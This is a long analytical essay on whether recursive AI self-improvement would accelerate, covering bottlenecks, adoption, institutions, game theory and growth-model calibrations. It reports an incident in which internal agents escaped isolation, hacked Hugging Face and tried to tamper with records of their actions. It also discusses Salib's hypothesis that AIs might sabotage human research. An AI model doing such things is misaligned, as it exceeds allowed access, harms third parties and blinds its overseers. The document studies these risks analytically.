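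He then gives examples of existing self-improving systems. Good manufacturing robots help make better robots, a large empire can conquer more land, and rich investors have more to invest, but none of these has led to explosive growth. In an interview on the AI Podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system soon makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science, where researchers must study longer to reach the frontier, their fields get narrower, and larger groups spend more effort on communication. He judges that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, despite an enormous increase in resources.

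Research on computing also supports the case for gradual progress. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. Such findings depend heavily on how performance is measured. In chess, for example, a player who gains 400 rating points has roughly ten times better odds against the same opponent. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in odds, and nobody knows which better measures intelligence.

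Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepts that every mind needs some experience of its environment, but says Chollet never shows that it needs a lot. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Yudkowsky also rejects Chollet's argument about people with high IQs. He argues that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans couldn't build one.

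The two disagree less about friction than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for experiments. He guesses that progress might become 50 times faster instead of 1,000. Bottlenecks would then remove 95% of the speedup, but what remained would still be revolutionary. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially over long periods because people found ways around one shortage after another.

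Chollet's examples therefore show that friction is normal, but not that it always outweighs the gains from self-improvement. An empire cannot redesign its soldiers, and its feedback takes decades. His point about the environment is stronger. AlphaGo Zero could practise entirely on a computer because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) revives the argument for an age in which AI systems do research. It claims that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that many problems arise only through slow, expensive work in the real world. Automated laboratories might then become excellent at AI research but remain mediocre at much else.

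### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how quickly AI changes other things than on how quickly AI itself improves. They distinguish four stages, each with its own pace: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, the decision by people and firms to try them, and their spread through the economy. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. Large gains came roughly forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors and retrained their workers.

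Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also doubt that progress speeds up in proportion to the amount of AI research. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the rest.

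AI laboratories are the obvious exception to slow diffusion. Their engineers use the tools they build and can change how they work without approval from a hospital or regulator. At Anthropic, staff wrote code by hand until 2023, copied short snippets from chatbots until 2025, and then began to let agents edit entire files. OpenAI's researchers made a similar change in 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes as the year coding agents took off there. That is two changes in working methods within about three years, compared with a forty-year wait for the benefits of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases are therefore good evidence about hospitals and factories but weak evidence about the self-improvement loop inside a laboratory.

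Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, takes a middle position in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese version of a journal article on AI and our economic future. He considers "normal technology" and an AI-driven growth boom the two plausible extremes for the next 25 to 30 years. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet lifted it permanently above that path. Jones expects the tasks that machines cannot yet do to limit the gains from automating the rest for some time. If AI eventually does nearly all of them, annual growth could exceed 5%. Another economist, Anton Korinek, warns that fully automated AI research could trigger a growth explosion within three years, as reported in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026). Both economists have joined Anthropic.

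### What gradual progress would look like

These arguments can fail separately. If one company automated its research and left all others behind, Hanson would be wrong, but hospitals might still take decades to change. The table lists observations on which the gradual and compounding views differ.

| Observation | If each round gets harder | If the loop compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending and computing power levels off | Progress slows soon afterwards | Progress keeps speeding up |
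| AI takes over most research tasks | The remaining tasks set the pace, and the overall speed-up is modest | Several generations in a row each arrive sooner than the last |
| One company automates its research first | Rivals catch up within months | Its lead widens |
| AI research no longer needs people | The wider economy changes over decades | Economic growth rises within a few years |

Faster progress would not by itself refute the gradual view, because companies have been spending more every year, which could explain the acceleration. Naam sees no sign of acceleration so far. Garicano and Imas do, but they still conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The strongest evidence against the gradual view would be progress that sped up with each round while spending and computing power grew no faster than before. If AI took over most of the research and progress only stayed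 on its old trend, the sceptics would have been right that new ideas were getting harder to find, even if that trend was fast.

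## The case that wisdom and institutions set the pace

Some people expect wisdom or institutions, more than the difficulty of the research, to limit the pace of AI progress. They often run four arguments together:

1. Developers whose building power grows faster than their judgement will waste effort, or cause failures that halt the work.
2. Wise people would choose to slow down, because the loop outruns deliberation and safety research.
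3. A wise AI would hold back from making a successor whose goals it cannot secure.
4. Law, review boards, procurement and local consent move at human speed, and the loop has to pass through them.

The argument about wise people is a reason why the loop should slow, while the other three are predictions that it will. People who confuse the two may assume that companies won't rush because rushing would be foolish, or that the case for slowing down has failed if companies do rush.

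### Building without judgement

Waste or failure can slow the loop only if the capacity to build grows faster than the ability to choose what to build, and the losses from bad choices are large enough to cancel the gains or stop the work. Some evidence for the first condition comes from Anthropic, where staff working with highly capable models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

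But waste would have to be enormous to cancel the gains. If a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments and each is half as likely to be useful, it still gets five times as many useful results. Waste matters more when it uses up something scarce, such as experimental compute or the time of the people who check the results.

Failures could do more to slow the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI, which had given roughly 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI published an account of the incident in July 2026 and the safety documentation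 for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. A failure would probably have to be much worse than this one to stop the work, and the pause would come only after the damage was done.

Good research judgement would remove much of the waste, but it is narrower than wisdom. A team can be excellent at picking experiments that make models more capable and still be wrong about whether to build those models.

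### Why wise people might slow down

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than the processes that reduce them. He uses the term broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work. AI capabilities would grow faster relative to technical safety research, deliberation inside the AI company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

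Ord also expects larger jumps in capability from one model release to the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The leader's advantage would also grow. If progress ran ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would trail by what is now two and a half years of progress. A single AI with bad goals could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

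Deliberation lags because it depends on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. At that pace the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Because people would still think, learn and talk at their usual speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that fast progress brings problems people should prepare for, not that it is worse overall than slow progress.

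The mismatch varies by field. Chan and colleagues note that in computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital and could speed up together. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

Institutions can also respond badly if they act in haste. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI. People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into adopting restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

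Safety research may keep up better than deliberation does. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

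Work on deciding when it would be safe to proceed seems to be at a much earlier stage. Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an October 2026 event of FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, where a working group was asked to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because some members pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured systems whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

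### What happens when a rival may go ahead

The usual reply is that a developer who waits will lose to one who doesn't. Conitzer, a game theorist, tests this with a simple model of two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer who starts gains 1 and does harm r to both.

Suppose first that the harms add up. If both developers start, each ends with 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. When r is 3/4, starting leaves a developer better off by 1/4 whatever the other does. Both therefore start, and each ends with −1/2 instead of 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

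The harms may not add up, though. If such a process is either fatal to everyone or safe, whoever starts it, a second one adds no danger, and each developer gets 1 − r when both start. The model then gives these outcomes:

| Harm r | Harms add up | A second start adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
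| 3/2 | Neither starts | Each does what it expects the other to do |

The bottom right case is closest to the common argument that someone else will do it anyway. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other may as well enjoy candles too, since the house will burn down either way. Yet both would be better off without candles, and neither gains by being the only one to light them. Conitzer suggests they might both light candles out of habit, because small candles had always been safe, even though only large ones are now available. He thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

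Real developers disagree about r, although the model assumes that both agree. One who puts it at 1/4 will start regardless of what the other does. If a second start adds no harm, even a developer who puts r at 3/2 then has a reason to start too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar selection effect, in which the actors most willing to take shortcuts on safety get ahead and more careful ones lower their standards to keep up.

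Competition is a good reason to doubt that wise people will slow the loop on their own, but it doesn't refute the view that everyone should slow down together. Anthropic thinks that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company is in front.

### Salib on AI that declines to improve itself

Many writers on AI risk expect an AI that can improve itself to do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual reason, which is that becoming smarter probably helps you achieve whatever you want.

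In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues against this conclusion using the standard case for AI risk. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to align its goals with their own. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same problem. The successor could pursue different goals, compete for the same resources and destroy its maker.

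Salib gives two reasons why an AI's attempt to copy its goal into its successor could fail. First, a goal may refer to the system that has it. If an AI values only the paper clips it makes itself, an exact copy will value only the copy's paper clips, and the two will compete for metal. Second, training can produce a goal that differs from the one the training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Its successor could learn yet another goal from the same rewards. The AI couldn't prevent this by copying its own learned goals, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

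An AI that changed itself in small steps would still face the problem. In a shorter version of the paper, posted on the Alignment Forum, Salib argues that once the AI's values had drifted, it would want to keep the new ones. It might be able to stop just before the drift, but probably only if it could already read its own goals.

Whether an AI would actually hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities:

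| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognising the risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising the risk | Improves itself to the limit |
| Recognising the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment |
| Recognising the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it has learned how to improve itself |
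| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because abilities tend to emerge from easiest to hardest. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AI systems did.

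Unwilling AI systems could still end up in an arms race with one another. Salib expects them to avoid it more easily than people do, since they might be able to show each other their code and there might be only a few of them. They might even sabotage human research, for instance by adding bugs to researchers' programs, and a plateau caused this way would not be reassuring.

The argument is weaker for improvements that carry little risk of changing an AI's goals, such as running the same system on faster chips. Salib replies that building the chips would take conspicuous physical work, and that a much faster mind might develop different priorities. The first reply is less convincing if people supply the chips. An AI with a simple goal might also find that goal easier to pass on, so the argument would restrain it less than an AI with complicated values. An AI that solved alignment would have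 no reason to wait, and its successor would share its goals, which might not be good for people.

An AI may also be unable to prevent its own improvement. Salib concedes that people could make AI superhuman whatever the AI wants. A company could train a reluctant model to do the work anyway, or replace it with a willing one. In 2024, GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear its successor. Yet Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and some of that work goes into building later models. Salib's argument covers only systems that understand their own goals and act to protect them. This excludes narrow systems that people use as tools to improve AI, which he considers a serious danger.

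Salib's AI holds back from improving itself to protect its own goals, whatever they are, so it needs prudence more than wisdom. Favaro and Clark, by contrast, suggest in Anthropic's essay that models unable to solve alignment might be "sufficiently wise to halt development". Such a model would be stopping for people's sake, so it would already have to be fairly well aligned.

### Institutions that move at human speed

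Institutions will slow the loop only if they are hard to speed up and the loop has to pass through them. There is good evidence that they are slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Some rules can become outdated in the meantime. For example, several governments use the amount of training compute to decide which models need extra precautions, but developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more compute when it runs.

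The self-improvement loop may not pass through these institutions. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, and could automate much of that research without anyone outside noticing.

New chip factories, data centres and power lines need permits, grid connections and sometimes the consent of people who live nearby. A town can refuse a data centre, though the developer may find another town. Customers who adopt AI slowly also provide less revenue for the next round of chips. These constraints would limit a self-improvement loop that depends on more hardware, but they would hardly affect one that runs on better software and the chips a company already has.

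A slow parliament would therefore slow the loop if AI developers needed a new law before each step. Otherwise, it falls behind, and its slowness becomes a reason for developers to wait. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. Institutions can fall even further behind because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, purchasing rules and privacy concerns may keep officials from using advanced AI when they need its help.

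### Using AI to speed up wisdom

People could try to speed up the work that makes capabilities safer instead of slowing capabilities down. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called an early version of this idea "differential intellectual progress", which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* also discusses. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply a similar idea to AI products. They want people to build tools for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiating agreements and verifying compliance, as well as tools that address specific dangers, for example by automating safety research or detecting new pandemics.

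Such tools would probably arrive eventually because people would pay for them, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that developers could bring them forward by collecting specialised training data, building scaffolds, setting aside computing power, or making the tools easier for officials to adopt. Even a small gain in time could matter. If a dangerous capability were a year away and the defence against it fourteen months away, speeding up the defence by three months would make it arrive first. Developers can also do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability often requires agreement, so the proposal is less vulnerable to competition than a pause.

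The tools also bring dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could support extortion, or lock humanity into choices before people are wise enough to make them.

AI could also help by giving people better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. They hope AI advisers could predict the effects of policies and help with hard ethical questions. Chris Leong's essay for AI Impacts, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, goes further and suggests that wisdom could compound, because wiser people are better at recognising good advice and noticing which assumptions to question. He imagines this happening in groups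 of people and AI systems working together, possibly across several organisations. Reckless groups would be less interested in wisdom and less able to start the process.

Leong offers this as a starting point for discussion, and he concedes that intelligence is much easier to train. Tests can show within seconds whether a program passes, but it may take decades to learn whether a treaty was wise. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that, in the near term, self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. If it does, the loop would create problems before it produced better advisers to help people with them.

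Some people would rather not automate wisdom yet. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, another essay from the same competition, recommends AI that reasons in explicit steps people can check, while people keep relying on their own moral intuitions. Conitzer doubts that people would really control an AI much more capable than themselves. Judges may already hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, he argues, so people would find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI's case for an even more capable successor. He also objects to automating alignment research completely, because whoever builds the automated researcher is doing the last human work on alignment and has to get it right without that researcher's later discoveries.

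Even excellent AI advice would come too late for some decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could seize power with AI of intermediate ability, before better systems existed to help prevent it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and leaders who take office before the acceleration may still be in office during the most important decisions. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance at everything, but once one was clearly ahead, it would no longer have a reason to share.

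## How strong and how fast a feedback loop must be to accelerate

The time people would have for treaties and better advice depends on whether the loop accelerates, and how quickly. Most attempts to work this out start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. It expresses mathematically the premise Good left unstated, that designers must improve faster than the next design gets harder.

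### Jones's equation

Let A be the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and let L be the number of researchers. The rate at which A rises is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the researchers would double the speed of discovery. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is lower. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up discovery by only 41%.

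The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ / A^β. If β is 0, the same researchers improve technology by the same percentage each year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves once technology is four times better. L then has to keep rising to keep growth steady, as it did in the chip industry. If L grows by a constant percentage each year, growth in A settles at λ/β times that percentage.

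### When AI systems are the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number that can run at once depends on the available compute, C, and on how efficiently they use it, so L = CA. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the percentage growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%. With the two values swapped, each doubling cuts it by 19%.

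Ord, who sets out this derivation, notes that it describes a growing number of equally clever researchers. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the same condition in doublings. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into software doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, and growth is steady if r equals 1. With steady growth in research, r equals λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

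Eth and Davidson illustrate the rule with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers, and four after the next doubling. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the first outcome "fizzle" and the second "foom".

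Progress can be fast even if the feedback loop fizzles. Suppose software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and software quality in the mathematical model becomes infinite in less than three months.

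### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, because it also applies to research by people. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's report gathers these estimates, most of them from the research institute Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
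| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using training data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. It is the typical efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant to AI than the other fields that Epoch AI studied, but the plausible range for the vision estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also uses the number of researchers as a proxy for their effort, and it measures how efficiently systems train, whereas the derivation above depends on how efficiently they run.

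Eth and Davidson first raise their best guess for r to between 1 and 4, because these efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and many gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the model holds it fixed. The final range includes both fizzles and explosions. Each adjustment is also a guess that changes r by up to a factor of about two, so the historical data leave the outcome open.

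The equation may also be wrong about very large workforces. It uses the same λ for ten researchers or ten billion, which implies that a large enough team could progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. A simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once.

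Trammell therefore adds another quantity, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI algorithms do, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it rise indefinitely.

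An r below 1 therefore still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so past data are little help in estimating his extra quantity. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their logs. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this, and still thinks automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

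### Several loops at once

Real AI development has many feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for combining them using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

Jones's equation with AI researchers contains two loops. In one, existing technology directly affects the next discovery, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the other, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% more AI researchers, who speed up discovery by λ percent, so the loop's strength is 1 × λ. Loops that return to the same quantity add up. Progress accelerates when their total exceeds 1:

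(1 − β) + λ > 1

This is the earlier condition that λ must exceed β. Cunningham and colleagues replace the number of AI researchers with the capability of AI models, so in their main loop better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to still better algorithms.

A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. This happens, for example, if better algorithms greatly improve models but better models hardly help research. The strengths of separate loops add, so several weak loops can together make progress accelerate. If the direct loop and the loop through models each have a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. A third loop with a strength of 0.3 would raise the total to 1.1 and make progress accelerate.

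Simple addition works only while a single quantity accumulates. Suppose that both software and chip technology improve over time and each helps the other. This example gives the percentage by which a 1% improvement in each one speeds up further progress:

| | Effect on software progress | Effect on chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1% better | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Chips 1% better | +0.5% | +0.6% |

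Neither loop could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.6 is less than 1. But if software and chips both become 1% better, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is more than the improvement that caused it. The number 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the table multiplies a mix of improvements once the proportions in the mix have settled. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds 1. If the two effects of 0.5% were each only 0.3%, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and progress would slow.

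*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for a network of research fields, where research and automation in one field can raise research productivity in others. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

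The economic loop can also work inside one company, when its better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening, though AI companies rely mostly on investors' money. They leave the loop out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips alone. These are subjective estimates. The loops rated likelier to sustain acceleration also involve more physical work, so progress could accelerate and still be slow.

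### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the main loop is already strong enough. They rearrange its condition into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and that research staff and experimental compute have also been growing about threefold a year. Because these growth rates are about equal, the return is about 1.

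They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across past models, tripling the training compute added about seven points to the index. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Their formula uses a factor of about 6.5 to convert index points into proportional gains.

They have almost no evidence on the remaining factor, the increase in research effort from each extra index point, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to accelerate. Since 1 × 6.5 × this factor must exceed 1, the factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

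When efficiency triples, models gain about seven points. At this threshold, each point raises research effort by about 15%, so seven points roughly triple it. With a return of 1, the next tripling of efficiency needs three times the effort, so it takes as long as the last one. If each point raised effort by more, each tripling would take less time than the one before.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. No published study measures this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold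 gain, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points. Meeting the condition would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period. The fourfold gain is the staff's estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Total research effort also rises by less than worker productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour.

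But an average can hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. If the first 12 points had made staff only 1.5 times as productive, each of the last four would need to have raised productivity by about 28% for the total gain to be fourfold. The loop would then be above the threshold now, even though the average was below it. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is likely increasing, so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

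The threshold is also sensitive to the growth rates in the first factor. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the size of the models and on whether they cover only pre-training or the whole development process. This table shows how the threshold moves if everything else in the formula stays the same:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
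|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold (hypothetical) | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, the 9% figure would be above the threshold. OpenAI's surge in internal coding suggests that research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. On the calibration's mid-range assumptions, the loop has been too weak to sustain acceleration, but other published estimates would reverse that result.

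Some assumptions are harder to check. The formula treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, although some evidence suggests that many algorithmic advances work best at large scale. It assumes that people, AI systems and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort. It also uses a return to research estimated from a period of steady growth, which would end if the loop took off. The elasticities may fall as other inputs run short.

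Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing factor. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share that goes to inference shows how much AI labour contributes. Data from 2023 imply that one index point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the inference share gives the gain in total research effort. Even at 30%, inference would have to take up about half of the research budget for the gain to reach the 15% threshold. This suggests the loop is still some way below the threshold, but the data are old and no company has published its inference share.

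In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration predates METR's November 2026 report.

### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement takes effect immediately. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a new model speeds up research only after developers have trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time needed to complete one loop the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth could ever approach infinity.

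He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The generation times must have a finite total because otherwise only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and if each round adds a finite amount, capability at that date is finite too.

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the lengths of the improvement rounds must have a finite total. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year, and so on, never take more than one year in all. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, also keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit, because the third and fourth rounds together last more than half a year, as do the next four together, and the next eight. When the total time is finite, even small gains are enough. Capability could rise by 1, then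 1/2, then 1/3, and so on, and still become infinite.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Like Yudkowsky's simulated Intel engineers, AI systems work on doubling the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, and the entire infinite series of doublings takes four.

Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen on the same dates, but after that the two cases diverge:

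| Doubling | Computer speed | Date with no minimum (years) | Date with a three-month minimum (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64× | 3.938 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 512× | 3.992 | 5 |

At the minimum, speed doubles four times a year from then on. This 16-fold annual growth is very fast, but it is still ordinary exponential growth, so speed never becomes infinite.

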